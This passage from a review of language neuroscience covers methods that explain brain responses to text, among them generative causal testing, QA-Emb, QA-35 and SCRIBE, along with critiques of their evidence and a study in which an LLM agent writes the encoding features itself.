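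The agreement in location is better evidence than the counts. Neighboring patches of cortex tend to have similar signals, so 47 patches amount to far fewer than 47 independent findings. The low rate in S03 shows that a high stability score did not guarantee success there. Data from only two people are not enough to call these areas a general feature of human brains.

### Can a failed search show that regions are alike?

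The language network is a set of regions, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to both spoken and written language. Some neuroscientists claim that these regions all do much the same thing. No single experiment can establish this claim, although a single difference would refute it. The team argues that GCT can help by searching for text that two regions respond to differently. If the search would have found any difference that existed, then finding none is evidence that the regions are alike.

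They located five language regions in each of two people and searched for text that would raise one region's response above the average of the other four, but found none. They also compared the regions' driving scores across all the descriptions. On average, the language regions were more alike than 94% of random pairs of similarly sized regions in S02 and 99% in S03.

How much this proves depends on how often the search misses a real difference. The search succeeded in five of six attempts on the place regions, three in each person, which gives a rough estimate. It failed to separate the OPA in S02 but succeeded in S03, so the miss may reflect a poor description or noisy data. If the search were equally good at separating language regions, ten failures out of ten would be strong evidence against a real difference between them.

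But the place regions differ in subject matter, which GCT is good at detecting. Two language regions could differ in how they handle grammar, or in how many preceding words affect them, and a search that starts from short phrases would probably miss it. The failure to find differences between the language regions is therefore evidence against differences in topic, but only weak evidence against differences in processing. The similarity scores also have another possible explanation. The pattern of responses was similar across regions within each person but very different between the two people, which could happen if some paragraphs held one reader's attention and raised activity across the whole network at once.

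*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence that the regions respond similarly. Across at least 1,000 sentences, the responses of the five regions correlated with one another at 0.47 to 0.83, depending on the regions and the group of participants.

### Driving the language network without a description

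Tuckute and colleagues mainly aimed to control the language network as a whole. They scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences and fitted an encoding model to the network's average response. They then used the model to search 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". In three new people, the first set raised the network's response 86% above that for ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 98%. When they presented the sentences in blocks to four more people, the rise was only 13% and the fall was 57%.

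Tuckute and colleagues chose the sentences without using a description, but afterwards they looked for what the effective ones had in common. The language network responded more to sentences that were improbable, ungrammatical or implausible. GCT would have trouble producing such a description, because these properties depend on how words fit together, and the phrases that excite a region would share no theme that reveals them. A failed GCT search may therefore miss differences in what the language regions do.

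GCT goes further in one respect, because the description is set before the scan and the results can show that it is wrong. Tuckute and colleagues have the advantage of testing new people. GCT tests each description only on the person whose data produced it, so it cannot show that the description holds for anyone else.

Both teams found that unnatural text works badly for controlling brain responses. Tuckute and colleagues also altered random sentences step by step to change the predicted response. The altered sentences raised the network's response but failed to lower it, probably because many had come to resemble word lists. The GCT team tried to produce a checkerboard pattern of activity in prefrontal cortex, using text from an algorithm that normally reconstructs language from brain scans. The text was hard to follow, and the pattern did not reliably appear.

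### What "causal" means here

An encoding model fitted to podcasts is correlational, as Antonello has stressed. In GCT the researchers decide what the text is about and then measure the response, so they can conclude that changing the text changed the response, but not that the description names the part of the text that mattered. A paragraph about food preparation probably also has more concrete nouns and more mentions of hand movements than the paragraphs around it, and either could drive the voxel's response. Microsoft Research therefore overstates the result when it writes that a region "lights up only if the explanation is right". For example, the occipital face area responded to text about personal growth, perhaps because such text tends to be about people.

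Separating a concept from the things that usually accompany it takes further controls. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes a system that does this for vision by generating pictures that contrast the two and using an encoding model to predict the brain's responses. Without this control, a large fraction of the brain areas that seemed to represent a concept would have been false positives. The GCT team used a similar control when they banned place names from the OPA paragraphs. They also wrote paragraphs that combined the descriptions of two unrelated voxels, and these generally raised the responses of both. For most of the 51 voxels, however, the team did not test the description against a close alternative.

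For example, the team doubts that anyone has a brain area for birthdays and thinks the "birthdays" voxel more likely responds to social gatherings in general. Paragraphs about birthdays would raise its response in either case. To test which is right, someone would have to scan the same person reading about weddings and dinner parties without birthdays. The team proposes this kind of repeated testing and refinement as future work.

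### Voxels that respond to several things

GCT gives each voxel one description, which cannot be complete if the voxel is polysemantic. To estimate how common polysemanticity is, the team compared encoding models that used the best single yes/no question about the text with a model that used many questions. The single-question models predicted responses about half as well on average, and the full model predicted 79% of voxels better. The team takes this as evidence that many voxels are polysemantic, but the evidence is weak. More questions would also improve predictions for a voxel that responds to a single kind of content if no one question captured that content exactly.

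The team tested directly whether two different descriptions could each drive the same voxel. For eight voxels in S02, they used two themes that SASC had found among the same voxel's phrases. For eight in S03, they took one description from each of two encoding models. In most cases only one of the two descriptions raised the response. The team suspects that SASC relies too heavily on the phrases with the highest predicted responses and would do better with a broader range of text. But the description that failed may have been wrong, and these scans cannot show whether a voxel has an undiscovered second preference or only one.

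## Predicting the brain from yes/no answers: QA-Emb and QA-35

Generative causal testing gives each voxel one description, which is a problem if the voxel responds to several kinds of content. Question-answering models instead start with many candidate descriptions, which researchers write as yes/no questions such as "Does the input mention a specific location?" An LLM answers each question for every stretch of a story, and the answers become the features of an encoding model. Each weight then corresponds to a readable question, and a voxel can have large weights on several questions.

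### From questions to a voxel's response

Benara and colleagues introduced the first version, QA-Emb, in 2024. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts, which asked it, among other things, to use its knowledge of neuroscience, summarize sentences from the podcasts, and imitate SASC's descriptions of voxels. Two smaller LLMs, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered every question about every ten-word sequence, and the team averaged their answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

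Elastic net, a sparse regression, drops the questions that add little, and ridge regression fits weights for the rest. The team compresses the recordings from 100,000 voxels into 100 principal components, the patterns of activity across the cortex that capture the most variance. They predict these components rather than each voxel separately, then convert the predictions back into voxel responses.

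Suppose a model has only three questions, and a listener hears "we drove forty miles north to my grandmother's house in". Leaving out the delays, the prediction for one invented voxel is:

| Question | Answer | Voxel's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input mention a specific location? | yes (1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Does the input include numerical information? | yes (1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
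| Does the input include dialogue? | no (0) | −0.3 | 0 |

The model predicts a response 0.7 standard deviations above the voxel's baseline. For "and she said no I told you to wait quietly", only the dialogue question gets a yes, and the model predicts a response 0.3 standard deviations below baseline. The voxel seems to respond to places and to be less active during conversation. Plotting one question's weight across all voxels gives a map of where the cortex responds to that kind of content.

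### How well 674 questions predict

QA-Emb reached an average test correlation of 0.116 across the three podcast listeners, 5% above BERT and 7% below the best LLaMA model. For listener S03, a version with only 29 questions reached 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000. The full set of questions reached about 0.14 for S03, so pruning reduced accuracy somewhat.

Benara and colleagues report a 26% improvement over Eng1000, but a table in the same paper lists averages of 0.114 for QA-Emb and 0.097 for Eng1000, an improvement of about 18%. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, the version published at the NeurIPS conference, has the same figures. The difference probably comes from the number of delayed copies of the features. With eight delays, QA-Emb scores 0.116 and Eng1000 scores 0.092, which gives 26%. The 0.097 matches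 Eng1000's scores when the number of delays varies from person to person. The 18% figure is fairer to Eng1000 because eight delays suit the older method badly.

The list of 29 questions also shows why individual weights should be interpreted carefully. The most important question by average weight is about skepticism or disbelief. The two least important both ask whether the sentence refers to a specific location or place, one using the word "mentions" and the other "references". Ridge regression tends to divide a weight between features that carry the same information, so each of these looks about half as important as a single location question would.

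### Cheaper answers and wrong answers

The training stories contain about 154,000 ten-word windows, so 674 questions require roughly 104 million answers from each LLM. To reduce this computation, Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, to imitate LLaMA-3's answers to all 674 questions in a single pass. The two models agreed on 88.5% of answers for the test stories. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the answer is no, but the brain predictions were almost as accurate as before. The average correlation was 0.111 with RoBERTa's yes/no answers and 0.113 with its probabilities, compared with 0.114 with the original answers.

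The LLMs' answers can also be wrong. The team tested them on 54 collections of labeled texts and found fairly high accuracy on average, but accuracy on "Is the input about math research?" was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, and the LLMs answered yes for most of them. Those texts averaged over 50 words, so ten-word story fragments should be easier.

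Random errors mostly average out because each brain image depends on many questions and several windows. A consistent error is worse for interpretation than for prediction. If an LLM answers yes to the math question for any text containing numbers, the "math" feature may still predict a voxel well, but its map will have the wrong label. Newer LLMs should make fewer such mistakes.

### Thirty-five questions

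In 2025 Singh and colleagues produced a smaller model, QA-35. They started with 606 questions, some written by hand and the rest by GPT-4, and narrowed them to 35 using stability selection, which repeats a sparse regression on different subsets of the data and keeps the features it chooses consistently. Most of the 35 questions concern touch, visual and spatial information, numbers, planning, communication, or abstract beliefs and values.

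QA-35 had an average test correlation of 0.097 in the three original listeners, 13.9% above Eng1000. This is lower than QA-Emb's 0.116, but Eng1000's score also fell, to about 0.085, so the 2025 test was probably harder. The team then added five people whose scans had not been used to choose the questions. Across all eight, QA-35 beat encoding models built on LLaMA's hidden states by 12.0%. With only five training stories per person, or about 75 minutes, QA-35's lead over the best baseline grew to 43.4%.

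The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase (2026), in *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues*, likes the work but finds these percentages a bit misleading. In the five-story comparison, Nastase estimates from the plot that the correlation rose from about 0.015 to about 0.025. The team also chose the 35 questions using the full training set, so even a model fitted to 75 minutes of one person's scans benefits from about 20 hours of scans from each of three people. The comparison is therefore not a pure test of learning from little data.

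### Why the comparison with LLaMA reversed

LLaMA was ahead by 7% in 2024 and behind by 12% in 2025. Ten-word windows and 100 principal components cannot explain the change, because the researchers used them in both papers. One likely reason is that five of the eight listeners in 2025 had only five hours of recordings each, and a model with few weights needs less data.

LLaMA's scores also depend heavily on the number of delays. In 2024 the best LLaMA layer averaged 0.121 with four delays. With eight, no layer averaged more than 0.111, while QA-Emb averaged 0.116. If Benara and colleagues had fixed the number at eight, QA-Emb would have scored higher than LLaMA then too. The smaller LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so eight delays require 32,768 weights, more than the 27,449 time points available to fit them. For S01, one layer of the larger LLaMA-2 fell from 0.095 to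 0.048 when the number of delays doubled.

LLaMA stayed ahead of QA-Emb and QA-35 in S03, the subject whose responses the models predict best. Its best layers reached about 0.15 in 2024, against about 0.14 for QA-Emb, and Nastase notes that it clearly beats QA-35 too. QA-35 leads in S01 and S02, but its lead in S02 disappears when the comparison uses all voxels instead of the 100 components. The questions seem to do best when the data are scarce or noisy.

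Nastase also suspects that the shared settings favor the questions. A language model can use much more than ten words of context, although Nastase doesn't expect a large gain from it. Reducing the recordings to 100 components may remove detail that only a larger set of features could predict. The most informative control would be compressing LLaMA's hidden states to 35 numbers. If these predicted as well as QA-35 with five stories, QA-35's advantage would come from its small size rather than its readability. Singh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a revised version. Their results support the claim that QA-35 predicts about as well as LLaMA under these conditions and is much easier to read, which Nastase also accepts.

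### Checking the maps

If the weights for "Does the input mention a specific location?" really show where the brain responds to places, they should agree with other evidence. In S02 they are high in the three known place regions. Singh and colleagues also made several broader comparisons:

| Comparison | Average correlation | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosynth, an automated summary of published brain-imaging studies | 0.17 | 27 questions with a matching keyword, in the best-predicted 10% of voxels |
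| New scans with stories written for each question | 0.16 | One person, whole cortex |
| The same scans | 0.43 | Best-predicted 1% of voxels |
| Maps from the other two listeners | 0.30 | All 35 questions |

The Neurosynth figure is probably too low, because many keywords match loosely. The keyword "time", for example, may come from studies in which people timed their actions. The new scans used generative causal testing on S02, with about two hours of stories in which each paragraph emphasized one question. This check is the most direct because the researchers controlled the text. The correlation of 0.43 is encouraging, but even in those well-predicted voxels only eight of the 35 maps were individually significant.

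Agreement between people shows that the maps are reproducible. It is much weaker evidence that the maps are labeled correctly, because a question the LLM consistently misunderstands would produce similar maps in everyone.

The team also asked researchers on four mailing lists to rate how important each question should be for predicting brain responses, and twelve replied. Their ranking correlated with the questions' predictive performance at 0.31 (*p* = 0.071), which is suggestive at best. The experts underrated questions about technical terminology and cultural references. Singh and colleagues think this is because these ideas are abstract and do not match well-known theories of how the cortex is organized.

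A simpler explanation may be that the question about technical terms partly measures how hard the text is to process. Technical terms are rare, and the weights for these questions form complex patterns near Broca's area, in the frontal lobe. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute found that a measure of how surprising the words are predicts responses in frontal language regions fairly well on its own.

### Recordings from electrodes

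Singh and colleagues also tested QA-35 on recordings from 1,268 electrodes in the brains of nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast. Electrodes capture much faster changes in neural activity than fMRI does, so the LLM answered each question about the current word, the last 1.5 seconds and the last 3 seconds, which gave 105 features. The team added features describing the sound and analyzed the 166 electrodes that the models predicted best.

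In the abstract, they write that QA-35 outperforms existing baselines on both kinds of data, but in the main text they say that the model with sound features "roughly matched" GPT-2 XL at many time lags. Nastase points out that QA-35 without the sound features is among the weakest models tested, close to simple grammatical features, and that LLaMA improves only slightly when the same sound features are added. The team suggests this is because electrode recordings depend more on sound. But LLaMA and GPT-2 XL predict the electrode recordings better than the sound features do, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The questions may instead suit fMRI better because the team chose them for how well they predict it.

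The electrode weights correlated with the fMRI weights at matching places in the brain, and more strongly for the best-predicted electrodes. This supports the maps, even though the prediction scores are disappointing.

### Different features, same predictions

Nastase's deeper objection concerns what a readable weight means. Take two questions, $q_1$ ("Does the input mention a place?") and $q_2$ ("Does the input mention movement?"), and a voxel with a weight of 0.4 on each. Now replace the questions with two mixtures of them:

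$$u = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad 0.4\,q_1 + 0.4\,q_2 = 0.57\,u + 0\,w$$

Both versions make the same prediction for every text. Ridge regression does not favor either one, because the squared weights add up to 0.32 in both. But in the first version the voxel responds to two things, places and movement, while in the second it responds to one, which we might call travel. This change of features is called a rotation, and researchers could rotate all 35 questions in the same way. The questions are convenient for people, but the prediction score does not show that the brain uses them.

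The selection step gives some reason to prefer one set of features. Sparse regression penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which is 0.8 for the questions and 0.57 for the mixtures, so it favors features that let the model use few weights. But it could choose only from the list of 606 questions, which did not include mixtures like $u$.

New scans could show whether the voxel responds only when a text contains both a place and movement. If so, both versions are wrong, because each predicts half the response when only one is present. If the responses to place and movement add up instead, the two versions remain equivalent, and the choice between them depends on which description is more useful.

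Nastase doubts that such descriptions explain much in any case. A map of voxels that respond to journeys does not explain why they respond or what they compute. For example, visual areas have positive weights for questions about sensation and introspection, although the participants were only listening. Nastase also sees an implication that Singh and colleagues do not emphasize. For decades, neuroscientists have run separate experiments to locate areas for places, faces, numbers and so on. If 35 questions about podcasts recover much of the same map, the map may explain less than it seemed to.

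### Ratings instead of yes or no

Two papers from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems use an LLM's judgments differently. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) starts from 65 properties that neuroscientists proposed in 2016, such as color, motion and pleasantness. Four LLMs rate from 0 to 6 how strongly each property applies to each content word, given the ten preceding tokens. The word "knife" therefore gets a different harm rating when someone is chopping vegetables than when someone gets cut.

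Kolling and colleagues checked the LLMs' ratings against those of 921 people, which tests the features more directly than QA-35's maps do. The correlations reached 75% to 81% of the maximum possible given how much the people disagreed with each other. The LLMs also gave lower ratings on average, by about one point in two of the three conditions.

They then compared SCRIBE with the published QA-35 answers on podcast scans from seven people. The two predicted about equally well over the whole brain, but SCRIBE did significantly better in the angular gyrus, where hidden-state models also leave much unexplained. We might expect two quite different lists of readable features to score similarly overall if neither matches the features the brain itself uses.

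Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, asked how much of LLaMA's success SCRIBE can account for. They fitted models with LLaMA-2 7B, with SCRIBE and with both, then calculated the variance that the two share:

$$C = r_L^2 + r_S^2 - r_{L+S}^2 = 0.039 + 0.028 - 0.039 = 0.028$$

The shared part is 71% of what LLaMA explains and nearly all of what SCRIBE explains. So most of the information that makes LLaMA useful here is also in SCRIBE's 65 readable properties. Nastase had asked for a similar joint fit with QA-35.

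LLaMA outperformed SCRIBE with only nine training stories, although it had done poorly against QA-35 with five. This time, Kolling and Toneva gave it at least 256 words of context for most of each story and fitted every voxel directly. The comparison is indirect because it involves SCRIBE instead of QA-35, but it suggests that Nastase's concerns about the test conditions matter.

Removing any one property from SCRIBE reduced the shared variance by at most about 3%, because related properties made up for the loss. Removing 20 together reduced it by 27%. A small drop after removing one property therefore doesn't show that the brain ignores that property.

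Sparse-autoencoder features are another readable alternative. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute found that these features, together with their measure of surprise, predicted responses to 200 spoken sentences better than QA-Emb's 29 questions did. The questions were at a disadvantage in this test because Benara and colleagues had chosen them using brain scans of people listening to podcasts.

### Features written by an agent

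In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) let an LLM agent write the features as a program. The agent sets every weight in code, sees the resulting score and revises its work. It is not allowed to train anything, so each change has to come from an idea it can state. The coauthors include Antonello and Gao but not Huth.

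They first had agents write small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, for 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication. With Claude Opus 5.5, every run reached 100% accuracy on new examples, usually by building a known algorithm into the weights. A fresh session could rebuild a working network for each task from a description of at most 200 words. For the brain, the agent writes a program that computes features, and ridge regression still fits the weights linking those features to the recordings.

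On electrode recordings from one patient, the agent's sound features scored 0.065 and Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, scored 0.070. Combining the two raised the score to 0.075, so the readable features captured something that Whisper did not.

On S03's podcast scans, the agent improved its word features slowly and stayed below GPT-2 XL's score of 0.079. Then its score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in one step, with new features that recorded only how far into the story each word came. Those features scored about 0.090 on their own. Mehta and colleagues traced this to the scans, in which the average response starts unusually high and ends unusually low whatever the story is about.

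Antonello and colleagues had already noticed the drift at the start and excluded the first 100 seconds of each test story. For studies that are sensitive to context length or story position, Mehta and colleagues recommend going further and removing about 80 seconds from both ends of every scan, in training as well as testing. The QA models probably gained little from this signal, because their ten-word inputs contain almost no information about how long a story has been running. LLaMA had a much longer context in Kolling and Toneva's comparison, so some of the variance it alone explained could reflect position in the scan. After the trimming, the agent could still write readable features based on meaning, and they predicted S03's responses about as well as GPT-2 XL did.
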